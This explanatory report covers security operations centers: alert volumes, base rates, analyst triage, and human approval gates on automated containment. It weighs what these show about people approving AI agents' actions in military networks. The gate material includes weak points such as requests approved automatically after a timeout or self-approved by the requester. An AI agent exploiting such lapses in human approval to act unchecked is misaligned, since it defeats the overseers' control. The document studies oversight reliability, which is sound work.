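# What alert fatigue in security operations centers says about human approval of AI agents in military networks

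## What does a security operations center do, and where does a person approve an automated response?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer networks, judges security alerts and responds to attacks. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, calls it the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response" in its handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). Some organizations run their own SOC, while others buy the service from an outside firm. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), a SOC usually has two to ten staff, though the largest have hundreds. Analysts spend much of their time checking what software has flagged, and in some SOCs they also decide whether software may cut a suspect computer off the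 network.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an employee in an accounts department opens an emailed document, which starts a hidden script that contacts an unfamiliar server. An endpoint detection and response (EDR) program, which acts as a sensor on the laptop, has a rule for that sequence, so it sends an alert, a message that some activity matches a rule or looks abnormal.

The alert goes to the central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management platform). A SIEM collects logs from across the network and compares them with a set of rules and a baseline of normal activity, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). The SIEM might group the laptop's alert with a firewall record of the outgoing connection and an odd sign-in from the same account. Without grouping, analysts would have too many raw records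 to read. In one case that Moosmann and colleagues took from a working European SOC, a scheduled internal scan for network weaknesses produced 2,034 logged events in four hours, which were behind just 15 alerts. Those alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the rules worked correctly but the activity they detected had a legitimate explanation.

A tier-1 analyst, usually a junior employee, looks at the alert first and quickly decides whether to dismiss or investigate it, a step called triage. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023), a study with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, describes triage as picking out the alerts "interesting" enough to pass upward. It lists four kinds of information that analysts use, drawn from earlier research. For the laptop, the analyst would want to know whether the alert is relevant to this network, whether other alerts surround it, how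 the machine normally behaves, and whether anything suggests that an attack succeeded. If the script turns out to belong to the IT department, the analyst closes the alert, and quite possibly nobody looks at it again.

An analyst who cannot rule out an attack escalates to tier 2. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes tier 2 as investigating in depth and carrying out containment, meaning any action that limits an attack, and tier 3 as hunting for hidden intruders, analyzing malware and tuning the detection rules. The senior analyst on the laptop case might find the same script on two more machines and isolate all three. An outside SOC may need the customer's consent to do this. Kersten and colleagues point out that the SOC has to convince the customer's contact person that the response is worth a possible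 interruption of business.

### Playbooks and SOAR

Most SOCs write down the steps for handling each kind of alert in a playbook. A playbook can be a page of instructions or a computer program, and *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks* (2023) distinguishes manual, semi-automated and fully automated execution. CACAO is a standard format for machine-readable playbooks. Sleeba C and Nath explain in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) that a CACAO playbook contains the workflow logic, the commands, the systems that execute them, and rules on who may share the playbook.

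Software that runs such playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. It takes in alerts, often from the SIEM, and sends commands to firewalls, EDR programs and account directories. For the laptop, a playbook might look up the unfamiliar server in a list of known malicious addresses, search the mail system for other copies of the document, open a ticket and isolate the machine. Lookups and tickets don't change the network, but isolation interrupts someone's work, so it is a natural place for a human gate, a point where a proposed action waits until a person approves or refuses it.

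Both playbooks and SOAR have known weaknesses. Kersten and colleagues report that written playbooks go out of date or cover only generic cases, and that in some outside SOCs they amount to automation rules that leave the tier-1 analyst almost nothing to judge. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behavior for an attack and isolate it, disrupting services. However, the first hands-on user study of SOAR tools, *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and Oesch, 2022), found benefits. Its 24 participants worked with six commercial products, which increased efficiency and reduced switching between tasks but may have made tickets less accurate and complete. The senior participants preferred a balance between automation and help with their own decisions.

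### Containment, and what it takes to undo it

The common containment actions are isolating a computer, disabling an account, blocking an address and quarantining a file. In principle, most are easy to reverse. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, documentation for its Defender security product, describes how isolation disconnects a computer but leaves its link to the security service intact, so analysts can still monitor the computer and release it with a button. Staff can also undo file quarantines, stopped services and disabled drivers, according to Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center*.

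There are exceptions, where an action is hard to undo or affects other machines. An isolated device behind some web proxies may fail to recover its connection, and Microsoft supplies a script for releasing devices that have become unresponsive. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines blocks the traffic of every machine on it. Containing a router makes other computers block communication with it, which can disrupt connections well beyond the router, so the product displays a warning and lets the analyst decide. Microsoft also cautions that an attacker may resume work on a device that staff release too early.

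Other responses can't be fully undone. The countermeasures listed by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, include rebooting servers and rebuilding compromised machines. Cutting the power to a computer erases its memory, including evidence such as live network sessions and, in some ransomware cases, the decryption keys. Sleeba C and Nath add that some official advisories recommend immediate shutdown to stop ransomware from spreading, while others recommend isolation first. The person approving a response may therefore have to decide on a proposal that experts disagree about.

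In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for deciding how much freedom security software should have, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important single criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". That seems right, though the cost can be large. If the software wrongly isolates a payment server for an hour, someone can release the server but can't recover the hour it spent offline.

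### Three arrangements

Ghanem distinguishes three levels of human control over an automated response. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it runs. A person *on the loop* sets limits in advance, watches the software act within them, and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, the software acts and they find out afterwards, if at all. Authors use these labels loosely. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, put "human-in-the-loop" in the heading of a level at which analysts mostly supervise. Checking whether an action waits for a person's approval is therefore safer than relying on the label.

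When an automated response waits for approval in Splunk's SOAR software, a set number of approvers must agree before a deadline, and a single denial from a primary approver stops the action. Requests that nobody answers move up to secondary and then executive approvers. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* also describes an optional setting that approves an action automatically if the user who started it has the right to approve it, so no second person is involved.

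Products differ most in what happens when an approver doesn't respond. Under the semi-automatic settings described in Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a pending action expires after seven days and counts as rejected. *Creating a Playbook with Approval Links and Timeout Handling* (f3rz, 2025), a staff post on Google Cloud's security forum, uses a five-minute limit for an emailed approval link as an example. ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action*, which belongs to a general workflow tool, includes an example in which a request is approved automatically if a manager has not replied within one business day. An approver too overworked to read requests therefore blocks actions under Microsoft's settings but approves them in ServiceNow's example.

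Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is a large-scale example of the on-the-loop arrangement. It contains devices and disables accounts during an attack without prior approval, and Microsoft states that the security team can undo every automatic action. Fully unattended operation is easiest to justify where the software changes nothing on the network. Ghanem would allow it for removing duplicate alerts and ranking the rest, but would require a person's approval before software isolates a production machine, unless the software is supervised and the team has tested automatic restoration.

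Many designs combine these arrangements according to risk. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a SOAR platform that automatically starts isolation when it detects malware but waits for an analyst's approval before acting on critical servers or privileged accounts. *AgentSOC* (2026), a design built around AI agents, sends playbooks with a high projected impact to analysts and lets lower-risk ones run automatically. Which actions a person sees therefore depends on how the designer estimates impact.

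It is unclear how common each arrangement is. In a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 70% said they let AI act with human approval and 14% said they let it take some remediation actions independently. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, and "human approval" could mean anything from carefully reading the logs to clicking an emailed link. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs but a defined workflow for them in only 36%.

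### Is the alert real, and should the action run?

In triage, an analyst decides whether an alert reflects a real attack. The same analyst may decide within a minute whether to approve a particular action in response, so triage and approval are easy to confuse. The analyst may reject the action even when the attack is real, for instance because it would isolate the server that hosts half the company's virtual machines. A good approver needs to know what depends on the target, which the alert may not show.

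Some products build the distinction into their permissions. In the security company Kaspersky's platform, a tier-1 analyst may approve the launch of a playbook, but only an administrator or someone with a separate "Approver" role may approve a response action inside it, according to Kaspersky's *Approving playbooks or response actions*. Microsoft explains that its automated investigation of email requires manual approval for any remediation but closes alerts by itself when it finds no threat. People therefore check for wrong actions but don't routinely check for wrong dismissals. If a person or the software dismisses a real attack at triage, no response is proposed for anyone to approve.

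### Measuring the reviewer

The same few measures apply to both jobs. Flagging an item means escalating it at triage and refusing it at the gate. The counts below are invented.

| | Triage of 1,000 alerts | Gate on 200 proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Items the reviewer should flag | 10 real attacks | 10 harmful actions |
| Flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Let through | 2 | 4 wrongful approvals |
| Items the reviewer should let through | 990 harmless alerts | 190 correct actions |
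| Flagged anyway | 32 | 19 wrongful refusals |
| Base rate | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | 8 / 10 = 80% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 2 / 10 = 20% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 8 / 40 = 20% | 6 / 25 = 24% |

The *base rate* is the share of reviewed items that are real attacks or harmful proposals. *Sensitivity* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and the *miss rate* is one minus sensitivity. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real attacks or harmful proposals. At a gate, a *wrongful approval* lets a harmful action run, such as taking a healthy server offline. A *wrongful refusal* blocks or delays a correct action, which may leave an attacker connected for longer. Approving a correct action too late also counts as a wrongful refusal.

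Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. An analyst who dismissed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time and catch nothing. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the analyst. If the same 10 attacks arrived among 10,000 alerts, the analyst in the table, working just as carefully, would still catch 8 but would escalate about 323 harmless alerts, and precision would drop from 20% to about 2.4%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits the security researcher Stefan Axelsson with formalizing this problem. Real SOCs can have far lower base rates than the example.

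So a reader can infer little about the other measures from a high figure for one. Microsoft reports precision, which it calls confidence, of 99% or more for the detectors behind its automatic containment. By the company's own classification, nearly everything the system contains is therefore an attack, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system never acts on. Moosmann and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether a benign trigger counts as a false positive, so two SOCs with identical alerts could publish different error rates.

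Ndichu and colleagues add two measures related to alert fatigue, the decline in care after long exposure to alerts that prove harmless. One is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The other subtracts accuracy some hours into a shift from accuracy at its start, Q(0) − Q(t). This second measure could easily understate the effect of fatigue. If the analyst in the table tired and missed four attacks instead of two, accuracy would fall only from 96.6% to 96.4%, but sensitivity would fall from 80% to 60%.

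Military cyber commands are starting to ask operators to approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to plan steps on a network and software tools to carry them out. Analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) have checked large volumes of machine output for years, and researchers have measured some of the results. How often would a military operator approve a harmful action, and how much can we learn about this from the record of SOC analysts?

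## How many alerts do analysts face, and how few are real attacks?

An analyst's miss rate depends partly on how many alerts arrive and how few of them are real. Few SOCs publish either number, and Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 studies they graded had tested anything in a working SOC. The most detailed public measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a University of Illinois research facility with more than 17,000 users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115.6 million alerts that the center's network monitoring tool, Zeek, produced between April 2018 and July 2022. They matched the alerts with the SOC's forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from those years.

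### Four years of alerts at one center

The center averaged about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020, a period that included heavy scanning by a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. From December 2020, when the center had better rules and blocked some sources automatically, the average was about 25,000.

Yang and colleagues identified the causes of the alerts for the second period only. Their abstract gives the resulting percentages alongside the daily alert range for all four years, and later papers such as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) also report the two together.

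| Cause of alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The share in the first row is about one alert in 13,000 before rounding. That overstates how often an analyst would see a new attack, because a single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks produced 13 between them, or about one alert in a million. The unknown alerts may include unnoticed attacks, but if one in a thousand of them came from an attack, the share would rise only to about 0.03%.

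Most of the benign triggers came from routine administration. Outside testers engaged by the center to probe its network set off 2.7 million, mostly in early 2022 while checking for one widely publicized software flaw. Failures in the logging system caused another 2.6 million. The researchers needed help from two SOC analysts to recognize such alerts, as well as lists of approved scanners, old machines and special projects, some of which the SOC had not documented. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

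NCSA isn't a typical company, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are biased. Much of the network is open to researchers around the world, and the study leaves out alerts from sensors on individual computers. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) reports very different figures. Analysts at Microsoft's customers graded 19% of incidents as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as benign positives, a category close to benign triggers. But an incident is a bundle of related alerts, analysts grade only some incidents, and the researchers capped the number of near-identical incidents in their sample, which removes much of the repetitive noise. True positives presumably also include attacks that failed. The base rate an analyst faces could therefore be almost anywhere between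 one in 13,000 and one in five, depending on how much filtering comes first and what counts as an attack.

### Attacks that set off no alert

Four of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA triggered no relevant network alert. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate account, which is hard to spot on a network where users sign in from many countries. Users noticed two of these attacks, and other tools or people outside the SOC found the other two. A perfect reviewer of the Zeek alerts would therefore have caught at most seven of the 11, or 64%. The detector missed the other four, so they should not count toward the analysts' miss rate.

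One of the four intruders had used the center's servers to mine cryptocurrency, so the SOC wrote new rules for that behavior. Later, someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin and set off one alert, on a day when Zeek produced 24,921.

Alerts can also come too late to prevent a break-in. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. The server set off 1,100 alerts before an analyst cut it off at 7:11, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine on the network in a four-hour window. Yang and colleagues don't establish why the response took almost three and a half hours, but they found that the SOC, which has fewer people working at night, discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

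### Seconds per alert

If all nine members of the SOC did nothing but read alerts for eight hours a day, they would have about 11 seconds per alert at 24,000 alerts a day and about 2 seconds at 134,000. Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts in the second period, which left about 13,800 a day, or 19 seconds each. The analysts actually had less time than this, because they also had to investigate past attacks, which took an average of 53 days from discovery to conclusion.

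Nobody works through a queue this way. An analyst who saw 1,100 alerts from one server would treat them as one problem, so the calculation doesn't measure how long analysts spend on the alerts they open. But it shows that they couldn't have opened every alert, so filters and habits must have determined which ones a person saw.

Filtering shortens the queue, but the remaining alerts can be harder to judge. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a SOC that received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025. After software removed duplicates and low-priority items, hundreds a day still needed manual investigation. In a sample of 596 alerts, more than half had no precedent that could have helped an analyst.

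### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

Making a detector more accurate often can't solve the problem, because attacks are so rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows why, starting from the example of a medical test. The same numbers work for a network. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one event in 10,000 is malicious. In a million events, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, are correct.

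In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags), then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When attacks are a tiny share of events (*b*), the false alarm rate (*f*) has to be about as small as that share for half of the alerts to be right. In the example, raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would add one correct alert. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alerts, but still only 9% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

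Axelsson's network example is a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be right. That share would fall to about 2% if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase at the same rate.

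The same argument applies to the analyst, for whom the base rate is the share of alerts that are real attacks. At NCSA that was roughly one in 10,000, as in the example. With 13,800 alerts a day, an analyst who judges 99% of real attacks and 99% of harmless alerts correctly would escalate about 138 harmless alerts daily, and only about 1% of all escalations would be real. This calculation doesn't account for any tendency of people to miss more targets when targets are rare.

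Axelsson also predicted that such low precision would teach staff to ignore alarms altogether. He extrapolated this from research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet tested it in computer security.

SOCs can reduce false alarms by narrowing their rules, but they may miss real attacks as a result. A SOC manager interviewed by Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, offered to eliminate every false positive in exchange for missing some true ones. *The Exclusion Ratchet* adds that triage affects only the alerts a rule has already produced, while narrowing changes the rule permanently. A hasty exclusion can therefore hide every later attack that fits it, rather than a single alert.

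### Do analysts see false positives as a problem?

Of the 18 analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue, though in the paper's introduction Kokulu and colleagues write that none of the 18 considered them one. More of the interviewees complained that their SOC couldn't see everything connected to its network.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one SOC, and it refers mostly to benign triggers, which are correct alerts set off by legitimate activity. Another interviewee gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. Many companies knowingly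 run outdated Java, so the rule fires constantly, and each alert is accurate.

Analysts could disagree about whether such an alert is a false positive, which Kokulu and colleagues define as legitimate activity that a system labels malicious. Some would count the Java alert because no attack took place, and others would leave it out because the rule worked. Interviewees who left out such alerts could honestly call false positives a minor issue while closing thousands of useless alerts. At NCSA, 49% of all alerts would count as false positives under one definition but not the other. Freitas and colleagues had the same problem when they trained software to predict analysts' grades. About 81% of its errors involved confusion with the benign category. They believe this is mainly because SOCs have no standard definition of the category and apply it inconsistently even within one team.

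Some alerts fit neither category well. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer who sold what was apparently some kind of drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The rule was poor, even though it matched the text it was written to match.

Differing definitions probably explain only part of the disagreement. Alahmadi and colleagues asked in their survey whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues reported whether they were a major issue, and false positives can be frequent but manageable. All of Kokulu and colleagues' participants corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and some were proud of how well this worked. The samples, both small and non-random, also differed. Ten of Alahmadi and colleagues' 21 interviewees worked for outside SOCs,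 compared with five of Kokulu and colleagues' 18. Outside analysts often know less about the customer's network, and some raise doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent.

More recent evidence favors Alahmadi and colleagues on the size of the burden. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives remained the leading operational burden, although respondents may have counted benign triggers among them. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because an engineer can rewrite a bad rule, but telling a benign trigger from an attack takes knowledge of the organization that the alert may not contain.

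### Surveys of ignored alerts

Claims that SOCs ignore a third or half of their alerts come mostly from surveys backed by companies that sell a solution. Cybersecurity Dive reported on one by the research firm IDC and the security vendor FireEye, in which more than a third of respondents ignored alerts when the queue was full. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by the AI vendor Crogl. The average organization surveyed had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, from the security vendor Prophet Security, gives a median of only about 100 alerts a day and a mean of nearly 1,000.

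These results are hard to reconcile. To investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts a day, seven people would each have to handle about 229, or one roughly every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. The median investigation in Prophet Security's survey takes about 45 minutes, and at that pace the seven could finish about 75 a day in total. The respondents must have meant different things by "alert" or "investigate". Some may have counted alerts that software had already dealt with, in which case NCSA would have left at least 45% of its alerts uninvestigated. The surveys also don't show how many of the ignored alerts came from real attacks, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

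The figures also change as other sources repeat them. According to *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations. The SANS Institute's web page for the paper attributes this figure to the institute's 2025 SOC survey, but the paper's abstract cites that survey only for a different finding, that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) lists neither number among its key findings. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an academic paper that models the economics of AI in SOCs, gives the same median as Prophet Security. However, it treats 1,000 alerts a day as the level of the largest organizations, while Prophet Security gives that number as the mean. The paper acknowledges that no standard benchmark for alert volume exists.

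No independent body appears to have published a figure for uninvestigated alerts in 2025 or 2026. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey, which also had sponsors, lists none among its key findings. Recent independent measurements cover the number of alerts instead. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in one week on a real company network, including those from an attack that the researchers simulated. All came from six rules in one of the company's several tools, and the researchers thought that this tool alone might produce more alerts than the company's analysts could handle.

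## How often do people miss real attacks in controlled experiments?

In an experiment, unlike in a working SOC, researchers decide beforehand which alarms are real, so they can count the ones people miss. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Roden and Layman, 2023) describes the experiment closest to SOC triage, run in 2019 at the University of North Carolina Wilmington.

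### Fifty login alarms

Roden and Layman recruited 52 volunteers, mostly students, and dropped one who failed an attention check. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 "impossible travel" alarms, which are triggered when one account signs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have made the trip in time. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones (50% false), and the other saw seven real and 43 false (86% false). Nobody told the participants these percentages or whether their answers were right, and they had no time limit.

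Each alarm listed the two cities, the time between the sign-ins, the successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user had a VPN, a service that can make someone appear to be in another country. A playbook gave typical travel times and described innocent explanations. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), a paper about the alarms and the software, gives two examples. In one, a user signed in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours, both times through an ordinary provider, so the right answer was to escalate. In the other, the sign-ins came from Miami and London 0.9 hours apart, but the Miami connection came from a mobile network. A phone abroad may connect through its home country first, so the right answer was to dismiss the alarm. Most of the false alarms were benign triggers like this one.

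| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 25 | 26 |
| Sensitivity, median (mean) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.86 (0.69) |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest | 0.31 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 1.00 |
| Precision, median (mean) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.33 (0.42) |
| Share of all answers correct, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Minutes for the whole task, median | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The typical participant in either group missed about one real alarm in six or seven. Roden and Layman found no significant difference in sensitivity (p = 0.098), so they rejected their hypothesis that a higher share of false alarms would cause more misses.

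That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a moderate effect. The medians are nearly equal, but the mean miss rate was 22% in the 50% group and 31% in the 86% group. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from a 3-point improvement in sensitivity to a 21-point drop. Participants in the 86% group had only seven real alarms to find, so each miss lowered a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

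Individuals differed much more than the two groups did. Everyone had the same training and playbook, but each group included someone who caught every real alarm and someone who missed about 70% of them.

### Why precision fell

Most of the drop in median precision from 0.80 to 0.33 comes from the different mix of real and false alarms rather than from worse judgment. The 50% group had equal numbers of each, so a precision of 0.80 means participants escalated real alarms four times as often as false ones. With a sensitivity of 0.83, they would have escalated about 21% of the false alarms.

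If people with these habits had judged the other set of alarms, they would have escalated 7 × 0.83 = 5.8 real alarms and 43 × 0.21 = 9.0 false ones, for a precision of 5.8 / 14.8, or about 0.39. The 86% group's median precision was 0.33 and its mean was 0.42. The change in the mix of alarms alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop.

The share of correct answers supports the same conclusion, at 75% in one group and 76% in the other. Roden and Layman's data don't support their suggestion that a detector with only 50% false alarms would make analysts significantly more accurate. Such a detector would save a SOC a lot of wasted investigation, but mainly because analysts would receive fewer false alarms to misjudge.

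The 86% group also took about 40% longer. Roden and Layman suggest that people may check more carefully when a system seems unreliable, or that they may have seen too few real alarms to learn what one looks like. Differences between the people in the two groups may also explain the gap. Roden and Layman describe the assignment to groups as random, but in an earlier master's thesis on the same experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden explains that a mistake with the login slips put an entire class of 20 students in the 50% group. Eleven people had volunteered individually rather than through a class, and most of them ended up in the 86% group. They took 23.6 minutes on average. If all 11 were in the 86% group, its other members averaged about 16 minutes, which is only 15% longer than the 50% group's average of 14.

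### Which alarms count as real?

A more serious problem is that, in the thesis, Roden scored the 86% group as having seen two real alarms rather than seven, which made the share of false alarms 96%. By that count, the group's mean sensitivity was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the 50% group. Its 26 members saw two real alarms each and missed only one in total. Roden concluded that a large number of false alarms might improve analysts' performance by teaching them what normal activity looks like.

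An account from four years later counted seven alarms as real, and in it the same group had the lower mean, 0.69 against 0.78. The participants' times are identical in both accounts, so the researchers seem to have changed which alarms they counted as real. Roden had designed one of the two alarms in the thesis to be an obvious worst case. If both of those alarms stayed among the seven, that group caught only about 57% of the other five. Rarity therefore appeared to help or hurt depending on whether the researchers counted the harder alarms as attacks.

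The alarms varied widely in difficulty. In the 86% group, the share of participants who judged an alarm correctly ranged from 100% for some alarms to 16% for the hardest. Roden and Layman found that people struggled with alarms about trips between European cities that were barely possible in the time, and probably escalated them to be safe. In the 50% group, four of the mobile phone alarms were too hard, perhaps because participants had overlooked or forgotten a line near the end of the playbook. A miss rate measured on one set of alarms is a poor guide to the miss rate on an easier or harder set.

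### Experiments with rarer targets

Even in the 86% group, one alarm in seven was real, compared with about one in 13,000 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Other researchers have made targets much rarer and have usually found that people then miss a larger share of them, which is called the prevalence effect.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested how the frequency of attacks affects people's handling of malicious email. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. According to Roden, the study had 30 participants in three groups, and the attacks were phishing messages or harmful attachments. Before starting, everyone had to catch at least 80% of the attacks in a practice set, so they had shown they could recognize one. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group, which was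 also the slowest to respond.

Sawyer and Hancock describe the decline in accuracy as logarithmic, meaning that accuracy falls by the same amount each time attacks become, for example, five times rarer. But they tested only three attack rates, which is very few for fitting a curve, and each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the result for 1% depends on about 30 emails. The curve also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually fall below zero. Extending it to one attack in 13,000 would be a mistake.

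The login experiment does not really conflict with this finding. As Roden and Layman point out, Sawyer and Hancock observed the effect only when 99% of the emails were harmless, and 86% may be too low to produce it.

In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, another set of email experiments, Sarno and Neider (2021) also found that people can become less sensitive to phishing when it is rare. They varied the number of emails too, whereas Roden and Layman didn't vary the number of alarms. A heavy load reduced accuracy when half of the emails were phishing. However, participants were overconfident, and their accuracy was close to chance in all three experiments, so rarity and workload only made a poor performance somewhat worse.

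Most of the evidence for the prevalence effect comes from visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture. In the best-known experiment, published in 2005 by vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, participants looked for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study, reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the lower share as 2% but describes the same pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms.

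These participants were not experts, but radiologists who read mammograms also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists read 100 cases, half with cancer, as one set. With the radiologists' consent, they also mixed the same cases into a hospital's normal work over many months. In North American screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the set but 30% in the clinic, as reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

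Reading mammograms in a busy clinic differs from reading a research set in other ways, which may explain some of the extra misses. Still, the experiment used professionals, identical cases and a realistic base rate. Wolfe reports similar effects for specialists who read cervical cancer tests and for newly trained airport screeners. He estimates that the rarity of cancer could account for about half of the cases missed in screening.

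The effect also seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity, since players had hardly ever seen the rarest items. An analyst could face the same difficulty with an attack technique that turns up once in several years, even in a queue with plenty of ordinary attacks.

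### A stricter threshold

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which calculates an ability to discriminate, written *d′*, and a threshold for saying yes, called the criterion. (They often call *d′* "sensitivity", but here sensitivity always means the share of targets caught.)

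*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. In each comparison, people searched once with targets in 40% to 60% of the images and once with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and this threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, not significant). The threshold shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

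People can miss many more targets just by applying a stricter threshold, even if they are no worse at telling targets from harmless images. Suppose people have the 7% miss rate from Wolfe's experiment and also wrongly flag 7% of the harmless images. If they tighten their threshold until they miss 30% of the targets, signal detection theory predicts that they will wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the harmless images. In 1,000 images with 10 targets, misses would rise from about one to three, while false alarms would fall from about 69 to about eight.

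The strict threshold therefore produces far fewer errors in total, and is a sensible choice if all errors are equally harmful. In a SOC they usually aren't, because an unnecessary escalation may waste an hour of a senior analyst's time, while a missed attack could leave an intruder on the network for months.

The shift is probably smaller than reported. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when researchers don't publish weak results. They also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But they expect nearly any future study of this kind to find a shift in the same direction.

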